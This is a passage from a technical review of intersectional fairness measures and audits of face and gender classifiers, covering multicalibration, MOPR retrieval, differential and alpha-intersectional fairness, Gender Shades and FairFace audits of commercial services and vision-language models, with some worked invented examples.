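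Hansen and colleagues also found that the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and they recommend trying simpler methods like isotonic regression first. Every group they studied made up more than 0.5% of the data, so the study doesn't show whether post-processing helps smaller groups.

These results are compatible with the face experiment. Hansen and colleagues tested each model on data from the same source as its training data, where ordinary training had already removed much of the error that post-processing could fix. Kim and colleagues applied a CelebA classifier to photographs from another source, where it made many new mistakes. Post-processing is more likely to help there, but it requires labelled photographs from the new source, which can also be used for retraining.

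Later studies are somewhat more favourable to post-processing. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also finds that uncorrected models sometimes leave little room for improvement, but that post-processing generally reduces the error further. Its method corrects predictions with decision trees instead of sorting them into bins, and matches or beats earlier methods.

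Depending on the method, a correction can lower multicalibration error or greatly increase it. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tried several corrections on a model that used US census data to make predictions about laptop computers. Isotonic regression lowered the measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032. Platt scaling, another standard method, raised it to 0.406.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) addresses the need for extra labelled data by estimating and correcting multicalibration error with weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the correct answer. On artificial data, the error of the estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts.

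### Proportional representation in image search

A search engine can also treat subgroups unfairly by leaving them out of its results. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, adapt the idea of checking a rich collection of groups to this problem. Their measure compares *k* search results with a reference population *Q*:

max over *c* in *C* of |(1/*k*) Σ *c*(*x*) − E_*Q*[*c*(*X*)]|.

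The sum runs over the results. If *c* is 1 for Black women over 60 and 0 for everyone else, the expression inside the bars is their share of the results minus their share of the reference population. The measure is the largest such gap across all *c* in the collection.

The MOPR algorithm first selects the images that best match the query. It then finds the statistic *c* with the largest gap, adds a constraint that limits this gap, and selects again. It repeats these steps until every gap is small enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

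Oesterling and colleagues tested it on UTKFace, a dataset of faces labeled by gender, age and race. They ran ten searches for occupations and retrieved 50 images each time. They aimed for equal representation, so each combination of the two genders and five race categories should make up 10% of the results. The table shows the average percentages.

| Race label | Men, ordinary search | Women, ordinary search | Men, MOPR | Women, MOPR |
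|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21.2 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| Black | 13.2 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Asian | 10.8 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Indian | 21.2 | 2.8 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| Other | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| All | 67.8 | 32.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

MOPR represented combinations of gender and race much more evenly than ordinary search did, but not equally. Asian men, for instance, still appeared almost twice as often as Asian women. Oesterling and colleagues write that MOPR achieved exactly equal representation, but this is true only of gender and race separately.

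The cause is probably the collection of statistics used in the main experiments, which consists of linear functions that add up separate scores for gender and race. Results can match the reference population on every such function and still have the wrong share of Asian women, just as a classifier can satisfy demographic parity for gender and for race but not for their combinations. Oesterling and colleagues also tried decision trees and neural networks, which can pick out combinations.

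In other experiments, Oesterling and colleagues used FairFace as the reference population, so results that matched it would include few older people and about twice as many Middle Eastern men as women. For each query, they also narrowed FairFace to the 10,000 images that CLIP, an image-and-text model, rated most similar to the words. If CLIP associates "programmer" with men, the reference population for that search will contain too many men. They warn that any bias in the reference data will carry over to the results.

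For the query "A photo of a programmer", MOPR reduced the largest gap almost to zero on UTKFace while keeping the results relevant. On CelebA, it did better than the other methods tested, but a gap remained. The researchers used a model trained on FairFace to predict the race and age of CelebA's faces, and they suggest that errors in these predictions may explain the gap.

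## Measures that sum up many subgroups in one number, and simulations that test them

An audit of FairFace's full intersections produces 126 accuracies. To compare classifiers, researchers usually reduce such a list to one number, and the measure they choose can determine which classifier looks fairer.

### Three classifiers, nine scores

In this invented example, an auditor tests three versions of a smile classifier on the same 1,000 photographs. The version called Improved is the most accurate for every subgroup, and the one called Degraded is the least accurate.

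| Subgroup | Photographs | Original | Degraded | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 200 | 96% | 86% | 99% |
| White men | 200 | 98% | 88% | 99.5% |
| East Asian women | 200 | 95% | 85% | 98% |
| East Asian men | 200 | 96% | 86% | 99% |
| Black women | 100 | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| Black men | 100 | 96% | 84% | 98% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 94.6% | 85.2% | 97.9% |

The largest gap and the largest ratio compare the most and least accurate subgroups. The standard deviation is the typical distance of the six accuracies from their average. Differential fairness is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' rates. Alpha-intersectional fairness combines the worst subgroup's error rate with a measure of inequality, and a parameter, *α*, sets the weight of each. Maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest difference between a group's share of the wrong labels and its share of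 the correct ones. A lower score is fairer on every measure except worst-group accuracy.

| Measure | Original | Degraded | Improved | Fairest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 18 points | 10 points | 9.5 points | Improved |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.11 | Improved |
| Standard deviation | 6.1 points | 3.1 points | 3.3 points | Degraded |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 78% | 90% | Improved |
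| Differential fairness, correct labels only | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Improved |
| Differential fairness, correct and wrong labels | 2.30 | 0.61 | 3.00 | Degraded |
| Alpha-intersectional fairness, *α* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.53 | Degraded |
| Alpha-intersectional fairness, *α* = 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 | Improved |
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.38 | Degraded |

Degraded ranks fairest on four of the nine scores, although everyone would be better off with either of the others. On two of them, Improved ranks least fair. These scores treat the accuracies as exact, but in a real audit, chance would also make the worst subgroup look worse than it is.

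### Differential fairness

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proposed differential fairness as an alternative to weighting each disparity by the size of the group. For every possible output *y* and every pair of full intersections *s* and *t*, it requires

e^(−*ε*) ≤ Pr[*D* = *y* | *s*] / Pr[*D* = *y* | *t*] ≤ e^*ε*.

The score is the smallest *ε* that meets this condition, so zero means that all subgroups have the same rates. The idea comes from the 80% rule, a US guideline on discrimination in employment. If a disadvantaged group gets a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as an advantaged group, that is evidence of adverse impact under the rule. A ratio of 80% corresponds to an *ε* of 0.223.

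The definition was meant for outcomes like loans and jobs, but it also applies when the two outcomes are a correct label and a wrong one. It then covers ratios of error rates as well as accuracies. Original mislabels 20% of Black women and 2% of white men, a ratio of 10, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30.

*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that compares only the rate for which higher is better. For accuracy, this version is the same as the logarithm that Kärkkäinen and Joo report for FairFace. Original scores 0.20 on this version, which is within the 80% rule, even though its error rate is ten times as high for Black women as for white men.

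The two versions also conflict on Improved. It halves the error rate for Black women, from 20% to 10%, but cuts the rate for white men to a quarter, from 2% to 0.5%, so the ratio of error rates doubles to 20. Such ratios are very unstable when errors are rare. The 0.5% for white men is one mistake in 200 photographs, and a second would bring the ratio back to 10.

### From full intersections to broader groups

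*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proves that a classifier that meets the condition for every full intersection of the attributes also meets it, with the same *ε*, for any smaller set of them. Since a broad group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, the ratio between two broad groups' rates can't be larger than the largest ratio between subgroups' rates.

In the invented table, Original's accuracy is 92.4% for women and 96.8% for men, so the accuracy version of *ε* is 0.05. Across the three races, *ε* is 0.10. Both values are lower than the 0.20 for the full intersections.

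An auditor who checks FairFace's 126 full intersections therefore gets a guarantee for the other 113 groups too. Size-weighted subgroup fairness doesn't provide this guarantee. With Degraded, the weighted disparity is 0.0072 for Black women and 0.0012 for Black men, but 0.0084 for Black people as a whole. Under a limit of 0.008, every full intersection would pass, but Black people as a whole would fail.

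The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because averaging can hide differences. The paper gives an invented example of university admissions:

| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | |

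*ε* is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for combinations of the two. All three come from the rejection rates. The university rejects 31% of applicants of race 2 and gender B but only 7% of those of race 1 and gender A, a ratio of 4.5. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, where only Black men and white women get the positive label, *ε* is zero for gender and for race but infinite for their combinations.

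### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, measure how differently two populations are made up. Their score is the largest value of

|Pr₁[*S*] − Pr₂[*S*]|,

where *S* ranges over all full and partial intersections, and the two terms are the group's shares of the two populations. The populations could be a training set and a census, or the people a classifier accepts and those it rejects. In the invented example they are the photographs with correct labels and those with wrong labels. Black women make up 20 of Original's 54 wrong labels (37%) but only 80 of its 946 correct ones (8%), a difference of 0.29.

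The maximum subgroup discrepancy picks out the same worst group as size-weighted subgroup fairness, but *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* warns that the two values can be very different and can rank classifiers in opposite orders. From the Original classifier to the Improved one, the largest weighted disparity falls from 0.0146 to 0.0079, while the maximum subgroup discrepancy rises from 0.29 to 0.38. Improved makes only 21 mistakes, but 10 of them are on Black women. The discrepancy depends on how the mistakes are distributed, whereas the weighted disparity also depends on how many there are.

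Němeček and colleagues prove that, with *d* yes-or-no attributes, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

4√((2*d* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

with probability at least 1 − 2*δ*, where *N* is the size of the smaller sample. As with subgroup fairness, the required sample grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for older measures of distance, such as total variation, it grows exponentially. But the constants are large. With ten attributes and 10,000 people in each sample, the margin is still 0.14 at 90% confidence. When the smaller sample consists of a classifier's mistakes, an accurate classifier will also need a very large test set to supply enough of them.

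### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off groups worse off, without helping the worst-off group. Going from Original to Degraded is an example, because the largest gap falls from 18 points to 10 while every subgroup, including Black women, loses accuracy.

Maheshwari and colleagues argue that overall accuracy may not reveal harm to the best-off and worst-off subgroups. When there are many subgroups, most people belong to neither of these, so harming those two can have little effect on the average.

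They propose alpha-intersectional fairness to catch it. If *b* is the best subgroup's accuracy and *w* is the worst subgroup's, the score is

*α*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *α*)(1 − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *w*)).

The term multiplied by *α* is the worst subgroup's error rate, and the term multiplied by 1 − *α* measures how far apart the two error rates are. For Original with *α* = 0.5, these terms are 0.20 and 0.90, which average 0.55. As with differential fairness, a score for full intersections also holds for broader groups.

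The formula printed in the paper leaves out the "1 −" before the fraction. Without it, the score gets worse as the groups become more equal. The paper's worked example, which needs the "1 −", compares a model with accuracies from 50% to 60% and a model with accuracies from 65% to 95%. Differential fairness ranks the first model higher, although the second is more accurate for both groups. The new score ranks the second higher only if *α* is above 0.81.

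The published experimental results, however, match the formula without the "1 −". In one experiment, Maheshwari and colleagues trained smile classifiers on CelebA, comparing ordinary training with four methods meant to improve fairness. They treated "Male", "Young", "Attractive" and "Pale Skin" as protected attributes, which gives 16 full intersections. The table shows false positive rates, averaged over five runs. The last column applies the formula with the "1 −" to these averages.

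| Training method | Best group's false positive rate | Worst group's false positive rate | Differential fairness | Published alpha score (*α* = 0.5) | Recalculated alpha score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 36% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 7% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

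FairGrad, which changes how much each group counts during training, is the clearest case of levelling down. Its best and worst groups both have higher false positive rates than with ordinary training, but its differential fairness score is slightly better. FairGrad is the least fair method by the published alpha score, but the fairest of the five once the "1 −" is restored. The corrected score rates it worse than ordinary training only if *α* is above about 0.82. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.5 by default and 0.75 when the worst-off group matters most, and at both values FairGrad still scores better than ordinary training.

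The test for levelling down is broad because it counts any method that makes either the best-off or the worst-off group do worse than under ordinary training. INLP counts because it raised the best group's false positive rate by one point, even though it lowered the worst group's by two.

Reporting worst-group accuracy next to the gap is simpler. In the invented table, this shows that Degraded is worse than Original for the group that was already worst off. Also reporting the best group's accuracy shows which group lost the most.

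Levelling down may be hard to avoid when there are many subgroups. When Maheshwari and colleagues increased the number of protected attributes on CelebA from one to four, the best method's advantage over ordinary training in the worst group shrank from 0.26 to 0.03.

### Simulated discrimination

A large gap between subgroups can come from the separate effects of race and gender, or from an interaction between them. If *P* is each subgroup's rate of approval for a loan, the interaction is

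*P*(Black women) − *P*(white women) − *P*(Black men) + *P*(white men).

It is zero when the separate effects simply add up.

Kanubala and Valera (2025) argue in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* that law and social theory reserve the term "intersectional discrimination" for cases where attributes interact. They simulated loan decisions to find out whether existing measures detect such discrimination. They generated five datasets of 10,000 applicants, on average half women and half Black. Three coefficients controlled how much gender, race and their combination affected the decision.

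| Dataset | Gender | Race | Combination | Total for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the decisions, including size-weighted subgroup fairness and a version of differential fairness. All four were lowest without bias and rose in the same order, from bias on one attribute to intersectional, additive and then compounded bias. They conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive or compounded bias than to interaction. In a further test, they strengthened the interaction step by step, and every measure rose steadily. The measures are therefore sensitive to interaction, but they can't be used to distinguish it from additive bias.

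The results for classifiers were similar. Kanubala and Valera trained a logistic regression on three quarters of each dataset and applied eight measures to its predictions for the rest. Scores were again higher when the data contained additive bias. Some measures also showed a disparity for the dataset without any bias.

The evidence that the measures are *less* sensitive to interaction is weak. The compounded dataset has the largest total effect on Black women, so its high score is expected. The coefficients don't explain why additive bias scored higher than interaction, but equal coefficients need not produce equal gaps in approval, because gender and race can also affect education, income and loan size in the simulation. Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each measure to run from 0 for the lowest dataset to 1 for the highest, which hides the size of the differences.

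The intersectional dataset doesn't fit their own definition either. That definition requires women and men to have the same overall approval rate, and likewise Black and white people. But the combination term affects only Black women, who are half of the women and half of the Black applicants, so it changes both of those averages too. These invented approval rates show the difference:

| Pattern | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Women minus men | Black minus white | Interaction |
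|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Only Black women affected | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Purely intersectional | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | −40 |

In all three patterns, the largest gap is 20 points and the largest ratio is 1.5, so no measure that uses only the highest and lowest rates can distinguish them. If the subgroups are equal in size, the largest weighted disparity is 0.025 for the additive pattern and 0.0375 when only Black women are affected. Size-weighted subgroup fairness can therefore be more sensitive to interaction than to additive bias. The simulation showed the opposite, probably because of the bias strengths that Kanubala and Valera chose.

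### When to call a FairFace gap intersectional

A gap between FairFace's subgroups doesn't by itself show that race and gender interact, because their separate effects can add up to the same gap. Researchers often call any such gap intersectional, which is accurate if they mean only that the groups combine several attributes.

An auditor can check for interaction by predicting the accuracy for Black women from the other subgroups. With Original, accuracy is 2 points lower for both white women and Black men than for white men. If these effects added up, accuracy for Black women would be 94%. It is 80%, so the interaction is −14 points.

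Whether race and gender interact in their effect on error rates can depend on the scale, so a claim of interaction should name the scale. Suppose the error rates are 2% for white men, 4% for white women, 4% for Black men and 8% for Black women. Adding the separate effects of race and gender predicts 6% for Black women, so there is an interaction in percentage points. But each effect also doubles the error rate, and multiplying them predicts the actual 8%, so there is no interaction in ratios.

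An interaction is also harder to measure than a gap, since it includes the sampling error of four subgroups instead of two. On FairFace's validation split, if accuracy is about 94% in all four subgroups, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 3 points either way. Adding age bands would make the interval much wider.

Whether a gap is additive or involves an interaction matters most for choosing a remedy. Removing the separate effects of race and gender would also remove an additive gap for Black women, but if the two interact, developers have to look at what goes wrong for Black women in particular. An additive gap is no less harmful to them, so finding no interaction is not a reason to ignore the gap.

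### Conflicting measures in face recognition

Companies that certify face recognition systems also have to choose between measures. In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the testing company Fime describes its evaluation of 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. It found that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that the right metric depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that Fime and its academic partners concluded from this work that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

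*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on much weaker evidence. It proposes an index of disagreement between metrics and reports values from 0.99 to 1.14, where zero would mean perfect agreement. The test grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by demographics. In the paper's table of example results, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index for that table is about 0.9 if high accuracy and high error rates both count as high scores, but 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate. The reported disagreement may therefore come mostly from comparing a measure of success with measures of failure.

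Another source of conflict is the threshold at which the software declares a match. A common test protocol uses a separate threshold for each race and reports the standard deviation of the resulting accuracies. *DenseFace* (2026) objects that real systems can rarely set thresholds by race. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) adds that the protocol makes systems look fairer than they are, because it chooses each group's threshold to maximise that group's accuracy.

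*DenseFace* instead uses one threshold for everyone, set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different white people produces a false match. It also compares about 50 million pairs of different people per group. The original protocol has 3,000, which would yield about three false matches at that error rate, too few to compare races.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 also recommends a single threshold. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), it calls for testers to report differences and ratios in both kinds of error for each group, but does not prescribe one number to sum them up.

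## Audits of trained classifiers and commercial services

Auditors have measured large gaps between subgroups in real classifiers, but the size of a gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on which photographs they use and what they count as a mistake.

### Gender Shades

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold as online services. Their audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), made the subject widely known.

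In two existing benchmarks, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one. The researchers therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of the members were women, and because skin colours in the African and Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the range. A dermatologist rated everyone's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the ratings into the lighter and darker halves of the scale. The table shows the percentage of each group that the services mislabelled.

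| Group | Photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Chance can't explain the result for darker-skinned women. Even for Microsoft, which had the lowest error rate for this group, the 95% interval is 16% to 26%. Skin type and gender also interact, at least in percentage points. If their separate effects added up, the error rates for darker-skinned women would be 7.7% for Microsoft, 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM.

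The paper's figures are consistent only if its error rate is the share of women who got the wrong label. But the paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of "female" labels that were wrong. IBM's rates imply that 177 darker-skinned women and 38 darker-skinned men were labeled "female", so 82.3% of those labels were right. The paper reports this figure as the true positive rate, so it seems to have swapped the names of the true positive rate and the positive predictive value.

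Picture quality could have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its portraits were consistent and its parliament had members with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one else, and the other two services also did worst on this group. Differences between countries are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But the South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so Microsoft's perfect score on them is compatible with a true error rate as high as 12%.

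Buolamwini and Gebru don't conclude that skin colour itself causes the mistakes. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the services' training data.

All three companies released new versions within months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year as *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies' error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests the publicity had an effect, although a company can improve on one well-known benchmark without improving as much on other photographs.

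### Four services on FairFace in 2019

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ between 13 and 16 August 2019, using FairFace photographs, which are more ordinary than the posed, well-lit portraits of politicians. They used 7,476 photographs, or 534 for each combination of race and gender. They left out people under 20, whose gender was often unclear from the picture. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the services, counting undetected faces as mistakes.

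| Race group | Amazon, women | Amazon, men | IBM, women | IBM, men | Face++, women | Face++, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92.3 | 96.6 | 91.0 | 96.6 | 88.8 | 95.9 |
| Black | 90.1 | 95.5 | 75.8 | 92.7 | 80.5 | 94.4 |
| East Asian | 92.5 | 94.9 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 90.4 |
| Southeast Asian | 91.8 | 91.4 | 85.2 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Latino | 92.1 | 98.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 | 86.5 | 98.1 |
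| Indian | 95.1 | 97.9 | 81.1 | 95.7 | 77.0 | 96.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 90.6 | 98.3 | 87.1 | 95.9 | 82.2 | 97.8 |

IBM scored 75.8% on Black women, the lowest score in the table, with a 95% interval of 72% to 79%. Face++ also did badly on Black women, at 80.5%, and even worse on Indian women, at 77.0%. Amazon was more accurate on Indian women than on white women, although Indian faces in FairFace have darker skin on average. Kärkkäinen and Joo conclude that skin colour alone is not enough to predict where a classifier will fail.

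The services also differed in how accurately they classified Black women. IBM's accuracy was 11.3 points lower than the separate effects of race and gender would predict, and Face++'s was 6.8 points lower. Amazon's was only 1.1 points lower, which is well within sampling error. Amazon's service was less accurate on women overall, averaging 92.1% compared with 96.2% for men, and slightly less accurate on Black people than on white people.

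### Faces that the software did not find

A service has to find a face in a photograph before it can label it. Amazon's found every face and those of IBM and Face++ found about 99%, but Microsoft's found only about 83%. (The paper prints a mean of 81.2% for Microsoft, but the 14 detection rates in the same table average 82.7%.)

If missed faces count as mistakes, Microsoft's mean accuracy is 80.6%, the lowest of the four services. If they are left out, it is 97.5%, the highest of the four. The gender gap also changes direction:

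| Microsoft's accuracy | Women | Men | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed faces count as mistakes | 83.0% | 78.2% | Black men, 71.7% |
| Missed faces left out | 96.9% | 98.2% | Southeast Asian men, 95.7% |

Kärkkäinen and Joo write that all the services favoured men, but Microsoft's did so only among the faces it detected. It missed more men than women, and Black men most often, at 26%.

The relevant figure depends on what the service is used for. A researcher who uses it to count the people in a set of photographs will undercount Black men, however accurately it labels the faces it finds. Someone who supplies photographs in which the face is already marked may care only about the labels. Leaving out missed faces can also make a service look more accurate than it is, because those faces may be the hardest to label. To compare the services' labels fairly, an auditor could use only the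 faces that all four found.

### The comparison with FairFace's own model

Kärkkäinen and Joo also tested a model they had trained on FairFace. Its mean accuracy was 98.0%, and its lowest accuracy for any combination of race and gender was 96.1%. They call these results an upper bound on accuracy, but readers could easily take them as evidence that the model is better and fairer than the commercial ones.

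The comparison is an unfair contest because the model was trained on photographs that came from the same sources as the test photographs and went through the same labelling process. Kärkkäinen and Joo had also used an earlier model trained on FairFace to decide which labels to recheck, so the labels and the new model may share some mistakes.

The model may also have trained on some of the test photographs. The paper doesn't say which split they came from, but the validation split has only 396 Middle Eastern women of any age, and the test needed 534 aged 20 or over. At least 138 of these photographs must have come from the training split or from the roughly 10,800 unreleased photographs.

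On faces from Twitter, news sites and pictures of protests, the same model's average accuracy was 94.4%, almost the same as Amazon's 94.1% on FairFace. This comparison is rough because the two sets of photographs may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that much of the model's lead came from testing it on images similar to its training data. Comparing the four services with each other is more informative, since none of them is publicly known to have had this advantage.

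### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words, so it can classify faces without special training. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an early audit by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had CLIP, an image-and-text model, classify 10,000 FairFace images, with non-human and crime-related labels added to the options. CLIP gave the non-human labels most often to Black people, and the crime-related labels more often to men than to women.

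*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,988 photographs from FairFace's validation split, 142 for each combination of race and gender. Three write their answers one word at a time, as most chatbots do. The other six are diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in the words over several steps, in any order. Each model received every face twice, once cropped tightly and once with more of the surroundings. The table shows how often five of the models identified the gender correctly.

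| Model | Type | Women, tight crop | Men, tight crop | Women, loose crop | Men, loose crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | Word by word | 93.1% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Word by word | 94.7% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| LLaDA-V | Diffusion | 73.1% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| MMaDA | Diffusion | 68.5% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| LaViDa-Dream | Diffusion | 96.7% | 83.2% | 98.0% | 92.2% |

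LLaDA-V was 21 points less accurate on women than on men with the tight crop, but 2.5 points more accurate on women with the loose crop. An auditor who used only one crop could have reported that crop's result as a property of the model.

The models also had to choose each person's race from FairFace's seven groups. With the tight crop, MMaDA didn't label a single Latino or Southeast Asian face correctly, and LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% of the Southeast Asian faces East Asian. Atabuzzaman and Thomas accept that these labels are ambiguous, but argue that ambiguity can't explain the failures because the models make different mistakes. For example, LaViDa-LLaDA often labelled Latino faces Indian or white, while LaViDa-Dream mostly labelled them East Asian. Their argument is convincing about which wrong labels the models chose, but ambiguity could still be one reason why all nine models had difficulty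 with these two groups.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas balanced the photographs across all 14 combinations of race and gender, but they report accuracy only for each race and each gender separately. The model MMaDA mislabelled 31.5% of the women in tightly cropped photographs, and the reported results don't show whether these mistakes were spread evenly across the races or concentrated in a few.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) also compares only women and men on FairFace and CelebA. It tests how well models identify the race of faces in FairFace and whether people in CelebA have wavy hair. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained for the task was 86.6% accurate, with a gap of 6.8 points between the genders. Llama 4 Scout, without such training, was 83.7% accurate, with a gap of 7.6 points. The largest version of LLaVA-1.6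 had a gap of 20.8 points and was only 44.8% accurate, compared with about 68% for always answering "no".

A model with a small gap can still have poor accuracy. On FairFace, CLIP had a gap of only 0.3 points, but it identified race correctly 57.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the trained classifier. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. LLaVA's average gap over five datasets grew from 3.9 points in its smallest version to 7.3 in its largest, while Gemma 3's shrank from 10.5 to 3.2. Not all five datasets were divided by gender.

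Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) tested race and gender together in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*. They showed five models 420 FairFace faces, 30 for each combination of race and gender, and had them guess each person's occupation from a list of 32. FairFace doesn't record occupations, so the study measures stereotypes, not accuracy. The models labelled Indian women "Homemaker" or "Social Worker" more often than women of any other race. One model's explanations cited a smile both for labelling a man an engineer and for labelling a woman a homemaker. The same model labelled a person in a turban "Criminal", and its explanation cited the turban.

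These examples show that such associations exist, but the samples are too small to compare most groups. Desai and colleagues report that asking for reasons lowered the total number of "Criminal" answers across the five models from 8 to 5, but a change that small could easily be due to chance.

*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) uses FairFace for a similar audit of healthcare professions. It merges the nine age bands into three, which cuts the number of full intersections from 126 to 42 and leaves more images in each.

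Age matters in gender classification too. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) measured how well versions of CLIP rank women's faces above men's by how female they look, with 100% as a perfect score. The scores were about 95% for Black people and 99.8% for white people. They also differed widely between age groups, most noticeably for children under ten. A version trained to treat ages and races more equally did no better than one without that training. Some of the age gap probably comes from the task and not the model, since Kärkkäinen and Joo left young people out of their own audit because the gender of people that age was often unclear.

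Atabuzzaman and Thomas, Tan and colleagues, and Desai and colleagues all tested models that anyone can download, so their results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

### What image networks encode about 126 subgroups

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of animals, objects and other things, and train it further on faces. Krug and Stober examined three such networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, to see what they encode about FairFace's 126 full intersections before that further training.

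Krug and Stober used linear probes. A linear probe is trained to predict a person's subgroup from weighted sums of activations, the numbers that one layer of a network computes for a photograph. If it succeeds on new photographs, the layer contains information about race, age and gender. They took up to 128 photographs from each subgroup, trained the probes on 90% of them and tested on the rest.

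In the middle layers of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the probes sorted the training photographs very accurately but did poorly on new ones. The training accuracy is weak evidence because a weighted sum can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, when there are more activations per photograph than photographs. The ResNet50 layer that Krug and Stober examined most closely produces about 100,000 activations per photograph, and they had at most about 14,500 training photographs. Accuracy on new photographs rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern, which is better evidence.

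The paper also lists the probes' most frequent mistakes, but these come from the training photographs and involve few people. The VGG16 probe labelled 18 of 115 Indian men in their sixties (15.65%) as over 70. The ResNet50 probe's most frequent mistake affected 5 of 115 people (4.35%).

Krug and Stober also averaged the activations for each subgroup and compared the averages as coloured maps, without using probes. The maps differed most by age, especially for the youngest and oldest people, and less by race. The maps for women and men differed mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when hairstyles, make-up and beards make gender easier to see.

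The study calls these differences bias, but they are not disparities in accuracy. A network must encode age to estimate it, and its estimates could be equally accurate for every subgroup. The results show that a classifier built on these networks may be able to use race, age and gender, but they do not show that it will make more mistakes for any subgroup.

### CIFA: subgroups combined with photographic conditions

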